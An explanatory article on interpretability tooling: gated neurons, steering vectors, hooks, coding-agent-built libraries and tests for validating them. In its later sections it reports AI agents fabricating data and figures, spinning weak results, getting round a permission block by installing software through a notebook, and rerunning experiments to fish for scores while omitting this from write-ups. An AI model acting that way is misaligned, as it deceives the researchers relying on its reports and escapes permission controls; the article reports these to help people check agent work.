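# Steering language models and inspecting their neurons with tools built by AI agents

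## What are neurons and steering, and what do coding agents change?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network computes with these weights. Most of their public work uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone with a large enough computer can run such a model, read the numbers it produces partway through a calculation, and overwrite them.

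Reading the numbers may show what a part of the model responds to. Overwriting them while the model runs, which researchers call steering, changes what it writes. Both jobs need custom software, and for years people had to write it. By 2026, coding agents were writing much of it. These are AI systems that write, run and debug code toward a goal set by a person.

### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal structure. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes up through the stack, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is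 the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers below have added, and it does no processing of its own.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier. The MLP then processes each token separately through thousands of hidden units, called neurons. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or roughly 459,000 in all. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

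The layers only add to the stream, so a researcher can split the final vector into each component's contribution. Steering is possible because a vector added from outside reaches the later layers in the same way as one added by an earlier layer.

The architecture doesn't single out individual entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and get a model with completely different entries but identical behaviour. Rotating the neurons would change the model's behaviour, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture singles out in this way. So it makes much more sense to ask what neuron 2,760 of a layer responds to than to ask the same of entry 2,760 of the stream.

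### The arithmetic of a neuron

In older transformers a neuron took one weighted sum of the residual stream and passed it through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most recent open-weight models use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums and multiply them. Write x for the residual stream as the MLP layer receives it, after a rescaling step. The neuron's activation is

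activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. It comes out large and positive when the vectors point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite ways. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero, never going below about −0.28. The neuron then adds

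activation × w_out

to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's output vector, fixed once training ends. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set out the same equation under slightly different names ("in" for "up", "Swish" for SiLU). They point out what separates these neurons from the older kind, which is that the activation can take a large value of either sign.

Suppose the gate input is 2 and the up input is −1.5. SiLU(2) is 2 / (1 + 0.135), or about 1.76, and 1.76 × −1.5 gives −2.64. If the output vector were (0.5, −1, 0), the neuron would add (−1.32, 2.64, 0) to the stream, which is the output vector turned round and stretched. The two inputs have four possible sign combinations:

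| Gate input | Up input | SiLU(gate input) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |

When the gate input is positive, the gate lets the up input through, so the neuron's activation has the same sign as the up input. A negative gate input keeps the activation small unless the up input is very large.

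A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different meanings, so it helps to treat the two signs as separate poles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who looked only at this neuron's largest positive activations would miss its main function.

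It is less obvious why a model needs two sets of input weights per neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) offers a partial answer, based on an analysis of the weights of 12 language models. It found many neurons that "double check". Their gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles, yet both seem to represent the same concept. Such a neuron responds strongly only when two different signs of the concept are present together.

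### Hooks, ablation and steering

To use these quantities, a program has to access them while the model is running. It can do this through a hook, a point in the model where a programmer can attach a small function. A function attached to the output of layer 16, for example, receives that output each time the model computes it, and can save a copy or pass a changed version on to layer 17.

Ablation is the simplest change. The tool sets a component's activation to zero, or to a neutral value such as its average over many texts, and the researcher checks how the model's output changes. In the worked example above, ablation would keep (−1.32, 2.64, 0) from reaching the stream. If the model still gives the same answer with the same confidence, the neuron probably contributed little to that answer, or something else made up for its absence. Ablation alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

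Steering adds something instead. With h for the residual stream at the chosen layer, the tool replaces it by

h' = h + c·v,

where v is the steering vector and c sets the strength. The weights stay as they were, and with c back at zero the original model returns. In Wu, in *mlx-lens*, a small library for Apple computers, the intervention is nearly a transcription of the formula, a wrapper round one layer that adds scale × vector to whatever the layer puts out.

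In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed the vector v from a pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer both times, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model continued a new text. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

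The method needs no training run and, in this version, only two examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the same reasons for its appeal. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), does not change the model's parameters and uses little computation. But it may not produce the behaviour the researcher wanted, as the paper's title suggests.

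A neuron's equation has the same form as the steering formula, since both add a number times a fixed vector. The neuron's number depends on the text, while the person steering chooses c. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". If that is right, a model already contains hundreds of thousands of steering vectors, and the difficulty is finding out what each one does.

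### Why many researchers left neurons behind

The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the texts that make it fire. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, using images instead of texts, and often found neurons with a clear subject, but also some that made no sense. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether cats and cars shared some subtle feature that could explain this, and concluded that they didn't. They called neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic.

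Neurons with several meanings make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them the model uses.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. If each concept gets one of those directions, the concepts interfere only slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network that had to compress five features (properties of the input) into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but it represented more of them,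 with some interference, when each was rarely present.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if those features seldom occur together. For example, five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart. When one is on at strength 1, its two neighbours register cos 72°, about 0.31, and the other two register about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every value and applying ReLU removes these false signals. But when two directions with a third between them are on, the middle one registers 0.62, and a false signal of 0.31 remains after the same steps. This error is rare if features seldom occur together, and the network gains three extra features, but the scheme fails if they occur together all the time.

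Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two. Researchers observed polysemantic neurons before they had this explanation. The essay mentions a 2013 study of vision models whose neurons seemed no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, and 2020 work on a small language model whose neurons fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

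A neuron can end up with two meanings in other ways too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in that case and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82 (lower is better). If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even though no features overlap.

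That argument led Bricken and colleagues to give up on training models with clean neurons, and to look for cleaner units inside an ordinary model. They worked on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Their instrument was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned features. Write y for the list of 512 neuron activations on one token. The SAE first computes a strength for each feature i,

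f_i = ReLU(W_e(y − b_d) + b_e)_i,

and then tries to rebuild y from those strengths,

y ≈ b_d + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

W_e, b_d and b_e are learned numbers, and each d_i is a learned direction, a particular mixture of neurons. Training penalises reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion sets of activations and studied in detail one SAE with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Many of the features, unlike the neurons, had a single clear subject.

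In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0 on a 2023 paper's scale from 0 to 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. He adds that a project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap list two further reasons for the shift away from neurons: representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons. Most tools built since then work on learned features or on directions in the residual stream.

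Researchers then ran into problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outsider's survey of the field from September 2026, different teams that decomposed the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which SAEs did not always beat simpler baselines. An SAE also has to be trained first and reconstructs the model's activations only approximately, whereas neurons are already part of the model. This practical advantage is part of why several groups went back to neurons in 2026, including Tigges, Kowal and colleagues in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Whether the field was wrong to leave neurons is disputed.

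### What coding agents change

Little of the mathematics above is hard to program. Computing a neuron's activation takes two dot products and a multiplication, and steering takes one addition. The surrounding work used to take days: loading a particular model, finding the names of its layers, attaching the hook in the right place, storing activations for millions of tokens, and building a page to display them. This work is fiddly, but there are plenty of published examples to copy from, and a coding agent can run each attempt, read the error message and try again.

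In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write that creating an interpretability tool or getting started in research takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They write for Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the internals of models. With one project they describe, users can ask an agent such as Claude Code or Codex to replicate a whole paper by writing a single sentence that names the paper and a small open-weight model. With another, one typed command extracts a steering vector, applies it and prints the steered and unsteered texts side by side.

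Hobbyists can now do what used to require a research engineer, and researchers can build a tool for one afternoon's question and throw it away. It is still hard to check whether the tool is right. An agent can fix a crash because a crash is easy to notice, but a hook on the wrong layer, or an activation recorded one token too late, produces wrong numbers that look plausible. The library *IRTK* offers more than 170 analysis modules, and its description says it was "Initially vibe-coded by Opus, so YMMV", meaning that a Claude model wrote the first version and it may not work well for every user.

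### The working loop

The resulting workflow has six steps: build, check, observe, form a hypothesis, intervene, and compare with a control. The "John" neuron can serve as an example.

The researcher asks an agent to build a tool that records the neuron's activation on every token and can set that activation to zero. Before using the tool, they check that it leaves the model's output unchanged when the intervention is switched off. They also use the equation to calculate an activation separately and check that it matches the one on the screen.

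Then they observe the neuron by collecting the passages where it fires most strongly in each direction, along with a sample of weaker ones. Suppose the strong negative cases all come just before a "John". That suggests the hypothesis that the neuron makes "John" more likely when it fires negatively. If this is right, ablating the neuron should lower the probability of "John" after a description of the password cracker, and should leave the probabilities of other names in other texts mostly unchanged. They then intervene by ablating the neuron and measuring these probabilities.

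If the probability falls, the researcher still needs a control, since almost any large enough disturbance will change a model's output. For ablation, a reasonable control is to remove a different neuron that was adding a vector of similar length at the same place. For steering, a reasonable control is to add a random vector of the same length as v at the same layer, with the same c.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible-looking explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Even causal analyses, which intervene on the network, can do this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions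 using a then standard analysis. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Coding agents make this error easier to commit because searching with them takes so little effort. If a test flags one neuron in a thousand by luck, running it on all 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B will turn up about 459 that mean nothing, and an agent told to find the most striking cases may well return some of those. The control then has to cover the search as well as the final example. Researchers can do this by running the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and counting how many striking neurons it finds.

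## How does a coding agent build such a tool, and how is the tool checked?

Over the 2025 holidays, Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a library, mlux, on a laptop. It reads and overwrites the activations of open-weight models and has browser pages for exploring them. In the README, the library's introductory file, Batson credits Claude with 99% of the code. That share is plausible because the core of such a tool is one short programming technique applied in many places.

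### Wrapping a module

In code, a model is a tree of modules, each of which takes an input and returns an output. The model contains layers, and each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module. The MLP contains three weight matrices, usually named gate, up and down. Gate and up hold the neurons' input weights, and down holds their output vectors.

mlux puts a wrapper round a module. The wrapper accepts the same input, hands it to the original module and returns the result, so the rest of the model runs as before. On the way it can save a copy of what goes in or comes out, or replace it.

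Access to the inputs matters for neurons. No module in a gated MLP has the neurons' activations as its output, because the multiplication that produces them happens in ordinary arithmetic between modules. But those activations are exactly what goes into the down matrix. A tool can read every neuron in layer 16 by wrapping that matrix and keeping its input:

```
original = layers[16].mlp.down
layers[16].mlp.down = wrapper(x):
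    cache["layer 16 neurons"] = copy of x
    return original(x)
run the model on the text
layers[16].mlp.down = original
```

The cache now holds one row per token and one column per neuron. A tool can wrap many modules at once and save each module's activations under its own name, so the results of a single run can be used to answer many later questions. Memory limits how much a run can store. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the neuron activations of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each.

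This code overwrites its cache every time the model runs. To generate text, the model runs once on the prompt and then again for each new token, so the cache ends up holding only the last token's activations. Someone who reads it afterward may mistake these for the activations of the whole text.

Steering needs almost the same lines:

```
original = layers[16]
layers[16] = wrapper(x):
    h = original(x)
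    return h + c * v
run the model on the text
layers[16] = original
```

To ablate a neuron instead, the tool wraps the down matrix and sets that neuron's column to zero before passing the input on. The program's last line restores the model. If the program crashes first, the edit stays in place, and every later result labeled "unsteered" will actually come from a steered model. Wu prevents this in mlx-lens with a Python construct that runs the restoring line even after an error. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, has built-in hooks that can replace the wrapper, but the hooks must still be removed afterward.

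mlux treats attention patterns as a special case. An attention pattern is a table of weights showing how much each token takes from each earlier one. Most fast implementations compute the weights and apply them in one fused step without storing the table, so a wrapper has nothing to copy. A tool then has to work the table out separately from the vectors that go into the step, or switch the model to slower code that does store it. The fast code skips the table for good reason. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million entries for each attention head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

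mlux serves pages to a browser for display. In a setup like this, a program on the laptop keeps the model loaded. The page sends it a prompt, and the program returns the tokens with their activations, which the page uses to colour the tokens. Loading a large model takes much longer than running a short prompt through it, so reloading it for every prompt would make the page too slow for exploring.

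The same delay slows agents down. The biggest lesson in *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of working with agents in 2025, is to give the agent a live notebook, where the model stays loaded while the agent runs and fixes small pieces of code. Agents that could only run scripts had to start again after each trivial error, and they left behind near-identical files with names like run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. The notebook also created a security hole, because some agents used it to install software when permission settings blocked them from doing so through the command line.

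### One-line commands and a shared engine

Users can easily read and change the wrapper in mlux, while Davide Zani's *InterpKit* hides it behind one-line commands. InterpKit works on any model from Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, including image models and language models that aren't transformers. In an example from Lin and colleagues, it loads GPT-2, subtracts the model's activations for " earth" from those for " aquatic", and adds the difference at layer 8 with strength 2 while the model continues "My favorite animal is the". The library has 22 such operations, including ablation, a comparison of two models, and an automatic search for the components responsible for an answer. To check its result, the search removes everything outside the chosen components and measures how much of the original output remains.

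The output of a one-line command still needs careful reading. Zani demonstrates the "scan" command of *InterpKit*, which runs several analyses and ranks the findings, on GPT-2 with the prompt "The capital of France is". GPT-2's top guesses are "the" (8.5%), "now" (4.8%) and "a" (4.6%). The top finding is that attention in the last layer contributed +204.7 to the score for "the", so a user who expected "Paris" gets an explanation of a different word. The figure is hard to interpret because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. If the same attention layer raised every token's score by about 200, it had almost no effect on the probabilities. The user would have to ask about "Paris" by name and compare its score with the score for "the".

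*NeuronScope MCP Server*, a very small project by Rudrendu Paul, gives agents this kind of command directly. It uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools, and returns its results as structured data. On the prompt "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is", GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo", and the tool lists neuron 97 of layer 10 first, with an activation of 7.84. It ranks neurons by activation size, which is a poor guide to their effect because a neuron's output vector may be short or unrelated to "Tokyo". Another command measures effects on a single prompt by ablating components one at a time, so it misses cases where two components compensate for each other. Paul includes that caveat in the data the command returns, so the agent receives it with the numbers, and more tools should do the same.

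None of these tools is meant for very large models or billions of tokens. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* shows that collecting activations on 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, but less than two days at 20,000 tokens per second.

Companies reach such speeds with inference engines, programs built to serve a model to many users at once. vLLM is a leading open-source engine. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that switching off features that were programmable during development can make a model much cheaper to serve. This leaves little for an interpretability tool to attach to. Goodfire found that it could not simply "hook the model and save the tensors", so it modified another engine, SGLang, to access the activations.

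Neuronpedia had the same problem on its public site. In January 2026 the site was using nnsight, a general library for reading and editing models, for several of its models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). By the end of August it had its own engine, interp-engine, which Lin (2026) describes in the announcement, *Introducing*, as built from scratch for all of the site's production work. The engine runs on vLLM by default and adds reading and writing at 34 standard hook points.

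According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from researchers at the UK AI Safety Institute, has the same limit. Access to the residual stream is enough for steering but not for inspecting individual neurons. The plug-in's developers found that coding agents could add further hooks fairly easily. On four machines, *vLLM-Lens* ran a full evaluation of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes.

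Lin reports that interp-engine runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model, at over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models. In a demonstration on the same model, both ran the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that translates an internal vector into the words it makes the model more likely to say. Interp-engine finished about seven times faster, with the same outputs. Throughput usually counts tokens across many requests running at once, so a single user would probably see a speedup closer to the one in the demonstration. The gain may be smaller still with a small model and one prompt at a time.

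The standard hook points probably matter more to most users than the speed. Model families differ in their parts and in the names they use for them, and a few recent designs have several parallel residual streams. In interp-engine, one name refers to the corresponding place in GPT-2 and in Gemma 4, and a diagram of each architecture shows where it is. An agent can look up the name instead of guessing. Lin expects people to use the engine directly or through an agent, which they can tell to use the library by adding a few words to their prompt. Lin also built the engine with AI assistance, "carefully directed and validated".

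### Testing the tool

Lin validated interp-engine by comparing its outputs on more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. This systematic comparison exposed several wrong outputs in the other engines, which people already relied on, and Lin helped fix them. Lin doesn't name those engines or describe the errors, so it is hard to tell whether the errors affected any published result.

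The comparison scripts are public, and anyone can check their own tool the same way, by running one text through both it and Transformers and comparing the activations. The activations won't match exactly, because the 16-bit format that most models use keeps only two or three significant digits. The comparison is most informative when the two programs share little code, because if an agent wrote the new tool by copying from Transformers, both may contain the same mistake.

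There is no standard procedure for checking such a tool. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has no established system for auditing experiments, and cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same question. Until there is one, users have to demand their own tests, and most of the useful ones take minutes.

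In a **zero-strength edit**, c is 0, and the model should behave exactly as it does without the tool. The comparison should use the scores for every token in the vocabulary, because the scores can change even when the generated text doesn't. If the scores differ, the wrapper itself is changing the model's behavior, perhaps by dropping part of a module's output or converting it to another number format. Repeating the comparison after applying and removing a real edit can also catch edits left behind.

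A tool that never applies any edit would also pass this test, so the next test should use an edit whose size the user can predict. If v has length 1 and c is 4, the residual stream entering layer 17 should differ from the unsteered run by 4 along v at each steered token and be unchanged at the rest of the prompt's tokens. A difference of 8 suggests the tool applied the edit twice.

The tool should reproduce a number that someone else has published for the same model and text. For example, *NeuronScope MCP Server* reports that neuron 97 in layer 10 of GPT-2 has an activation of about 7.84 on the "Tokyo" prompt. A mismatch isn't always a bug, and finding its cause often teaches the user what the tool really does. TransformerLens, the underlying library, by default puts a start-of-text token before the prompt, and a tool that leaves it out will get different activations for the same words.

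**Hook position.** Since layers only add to the residual stream, the stream leaving a layer should equal the stream entering it plus what attention and the MLP added. If the recorded values don't sum correctly, one of the hooks is in the wrong place. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the attention and MLP outputs before adding them, so a hook placed before the rescaling fails this test.

Layer numbers should be checked separately. Transformers can return the residual stream at every depth as a list, but the first entry is the stream before any layer has run. If entries and layers are both counted from zero, entry 16 is therefore the output of layer 15. Sample texts are unlikely to reveal this error, because neighbouring layers have similar streams and steering one layer too early will often work nearly as well.

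**Chat template.** Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers around each turn, and the models behave differently without them. *InterpKit* applies the format automatically and can print the finished prompt. With any tool, a user can check the format by looking at the exact list of tokens that reached the model. The list makes it easy to spot missing markers, or a doubled start marker, which appears when two pieces of software each add one. It also shows which token is last. In a formatted prompt this is usually a marker, so a tool that reads the last token usually isn't reading the last word of the question.

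In GPT-2 and Llama, " love" with a leading space and "love" without one are different tokens, and running text normally contains the version with the space. Zani's library prints a warning when a user leaves the space out of a steering command.

A user can check a steering vector by comparing it with random vectors of the same length. A hundred are better than one, because the user can count how many work as well as the real vector. But even a hundred may be too easy to beat. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so it may miss everything the model is sensitive to. A harder control is to shuffle which of the original prompts count as positive and which as negative, then compute a new vector of the same length. If the shuffled vectors work too, the original effect had little to do with the concept. Méloux and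 colleagues argue more generally that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so laptop users often work with the smaller version. Because quantising changes the model slightly, the user should run a few hundred texts through both versions, on a rented machine if necessary, and compare the activations of the neurons in question and the effect of the steering vector. If the effect appears only at 4 bits, it is a finding about the 4-bit model and not the 16-bit one.

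To save time, tools run several texts together in a batch and pad the shorter ones to equal length. Padding at the front shifts every position, so the fifth token of a text may sit in the ninth place of its row. Inference engines make this worse by adding new requests to the batch as old ones finish, so tokens from unrelated texts pass through the model in one block. To test for mix-ups, a user can run a text alone and then alongside 31 others, and compare its scores. The user can then steer only that text and check that the other 31 keep their scores. Very small differences are normal, because the order of additions inside the chip depends on the size of the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows, which is another reason to compare scores instead of finished texts.

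The choice of processor can also cause errors. *NeuronScope MCP Server* avoids the graphics processor on Apple computers unless a user asks for it, because PyTorch's software for that processor can return wrong values for some operations without warning. MacBook users can check for this by running at least one example on both the graphics processor and the ordinary processor and comparing the results.

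### Replicating a whole paper

Replicating a published experiment tests both the tool and the user's method. Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability through the ARENA course, built a harness for this called MechInterp-Replication. A harness is a fixed set of instructions and code within which an agent works. Given a one-sentence request, the agent runs a paper's experiments and submits the results to a shared collection. The harness works on a MacBook with a small model. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. It covered six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and came with a separate review.

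Lin and colleagues liked the idea but hoped the harness would produce code and notebooks as well as data and written summaries, so that others could rerun a replication quickly. They also wanted to compare its results with replications done by people. Without that comparison, a failed replication could mean that the agent made a mistake or that a model with 1 billion parameters lacks something a much larger one has. It makes sense to try the original model first if its weights are public.

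A successful replication can also mislead, because the agent may have known the answer beforehand. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method and compared the results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, which was probably in its training data, and didn't mention that method in its write-up. An agent replicating a well-known steering paper could likewise produce the expected table without a working tool. This is much harder if the user adds one case that isn't in the paper and works out the answer separately.

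### Errors that agents make

Goodfire distinguishes agents that develop software from agents that run experiments. A developer agent can run the tests and keep repairing the code until they pass. An agent running experiments has no comparable signal to show when it should accept a negative result or when a result is too good to be true.

The validation tests above are useful partly because they turn some of the research problem back into a software problem. Each test has an answer the user knows in advance, and an agent can run it automatically. Some established libraries come with such tests. Chanin and colleagues report dozens of new tests for circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open-source library for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, to check that its attributions and interventions work as expected.

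Agents can do well when they have a score to improve. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin had Claude improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark whose true features were known. Claude found a 2010 dictionary-learning paper that Chanin had never heard of, adapted its algorithm, and gained a few percentage points. At the time, it was not known whether the improvements carried over to real language models, and this could not be determined from scores on the artificial benchmark.

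Without a score to check their work against, the agents that Goodfire used in 2025 tended to overstate their results. When a bug or a blocked download stopped them, some made up data and drew the figure they expected to get. Some presented failures in a positive light, for instance by describing an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal" or by featuring the one input in a hundred that had worked. Others mistook bugs for breakthroughs and accepted an accuracy of 100% without question.

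In a steering experiment, an agent that can't load an 8-billion-parameter model might use a smaller one without saying so. Comparing an activation with a published value would expose the swap. An agent might also show only the prompt on which the vector worked best, which the user can prevent by choosing the prompts beforehand and asking for all the outputs. If ablating a single neuron appears to change every answer, the first thing to check is the zero-strength edit, because the wrapper itself may be breaking the model.

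Goodfire's account is over a year old, and Goodfire expected many of these habits to fade as models improved. The experiment by Owen and Bye, from October 2026, shows that some have lasted. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Neither agent had seen the human method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, or 35% on a generous reading, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both agents then repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

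The task was about training methods, so the percentages don't transfer to interpretability, but an agent can fish for good results there too. A steering experiment has a layer, a strength, a pair of prompts and a random seed to choose, and an agent can try every combination overnight. Suppose a vector does nothing and chance moves the score by about 3 points from one run to the next. The best of 20 runs will then show an improvement of 5 or 6 points on average. Testing a random vector once at the winning setting won't reveal the problem, because that vector didn't get 20 attempts. A fair test either gives the control vectors the same search or chooses the setting on one set of prompts and measures its effect once on another. The log is a safer source for the number of attempts than the write-up, which according to Owen and Bye can mislead without containing anything directly untrue.

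A second agent can do some of this checking. Goodfire used critic agents to review finished experiments and other agents to watch for shortcuts during the work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Using a critic from a different developer seems sensible, since two copies of one model may overlook the same thing. The same worry applies to Goodfire's suggestion to run several agents on one question and treat their agreement as replication. Goodfire gives examples but no error rates, so it is unclear how many errors a critic misses.

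*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system in which a reviewing agent checks interpretability research by reading the written account and rerunning the code. It finds failures that a reader of the account alone would miss. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan explains that the system needs the plan, code and finding of the agent under review. The system then checks whether the work followed the plan, whether a rerun gives the same result, and whether the finding holds beyond the original cases.

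A rerun should expose invented data and numbers that don't match the code. It won't expose a hook on the wrong layer, since the same code will read the same wrong layer again. To catch that, the user needs tests of the tool itself, with expected values that the agent can't edit. The safest course is to run those tests on a fresh copy of the code, outside the agent's session, because some agents got round a permission block through a notebook. These checks take a person's time, which Goodfire found to be the main bottleneck in 2025, when its agents finished experiments faster than its researchers could check them.

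## How is a steering vector made, and how well does it steer?

Turner and colleagues made their "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair of prompts. The vector includes every difference between the two words, not just sentiment, so most later work averages over many pairs. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA) or difference of means. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the single-pair method also adds the vector at one token position, while CAA adds it at every position during generation.

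### From paired texts to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more formally. They write pairs of texts that say the same thing in two registers, such as "I should be grateful for an early reply" and "get back to me asap". They run each text through the model and record the residual stream at one layer and one token. In a toy model whose stream has only three entries, three pairs might give these numbers:

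| Pair | Formal text | Casual text | Formal minus casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.1, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.5, −1.0) | (1.0, 0.6, 1.8) |
| 2 | (0.4, −2.0, 1.5) | (−1.0, −1.6, 0.3) | (1.4, −0.4, 1.2) |
| 3 | (1.7, 3.0, 0.9) | (0.5, 3.2, −0.9) | (1.2, −0.2, 1.8) |

The average of the last column is (1.2, 0, 1.6). In symbols, with h⁺ for the formal recordings, h⁻ for the casual ones and N pairs,

v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).

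The second entry seems to depend on the texts' topic. It ranges from −2.0 to 3.2 across the pairs but changes little within a pair, so its average difference within pairs is close to zero.

The researcher next divides the average by its length, 2, to get (0.6, 0, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and then chooses how far to push. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) expresses the push as a share of the residual stream's typical length at that layer. This is sensible because the stream's scale varies with depth and between models, so a strength of 4 may be tiny in one case and damaging in another. The six toy recordings have an average length of about 2.5, so a 20% push has length 0.5 and adds (0.3, 0, 0.4). This moves a new token from (−0.8, 2.0, −0.5) to (−0.5, 2.0, −0.1), which makes it a little more formal without changing its subject.

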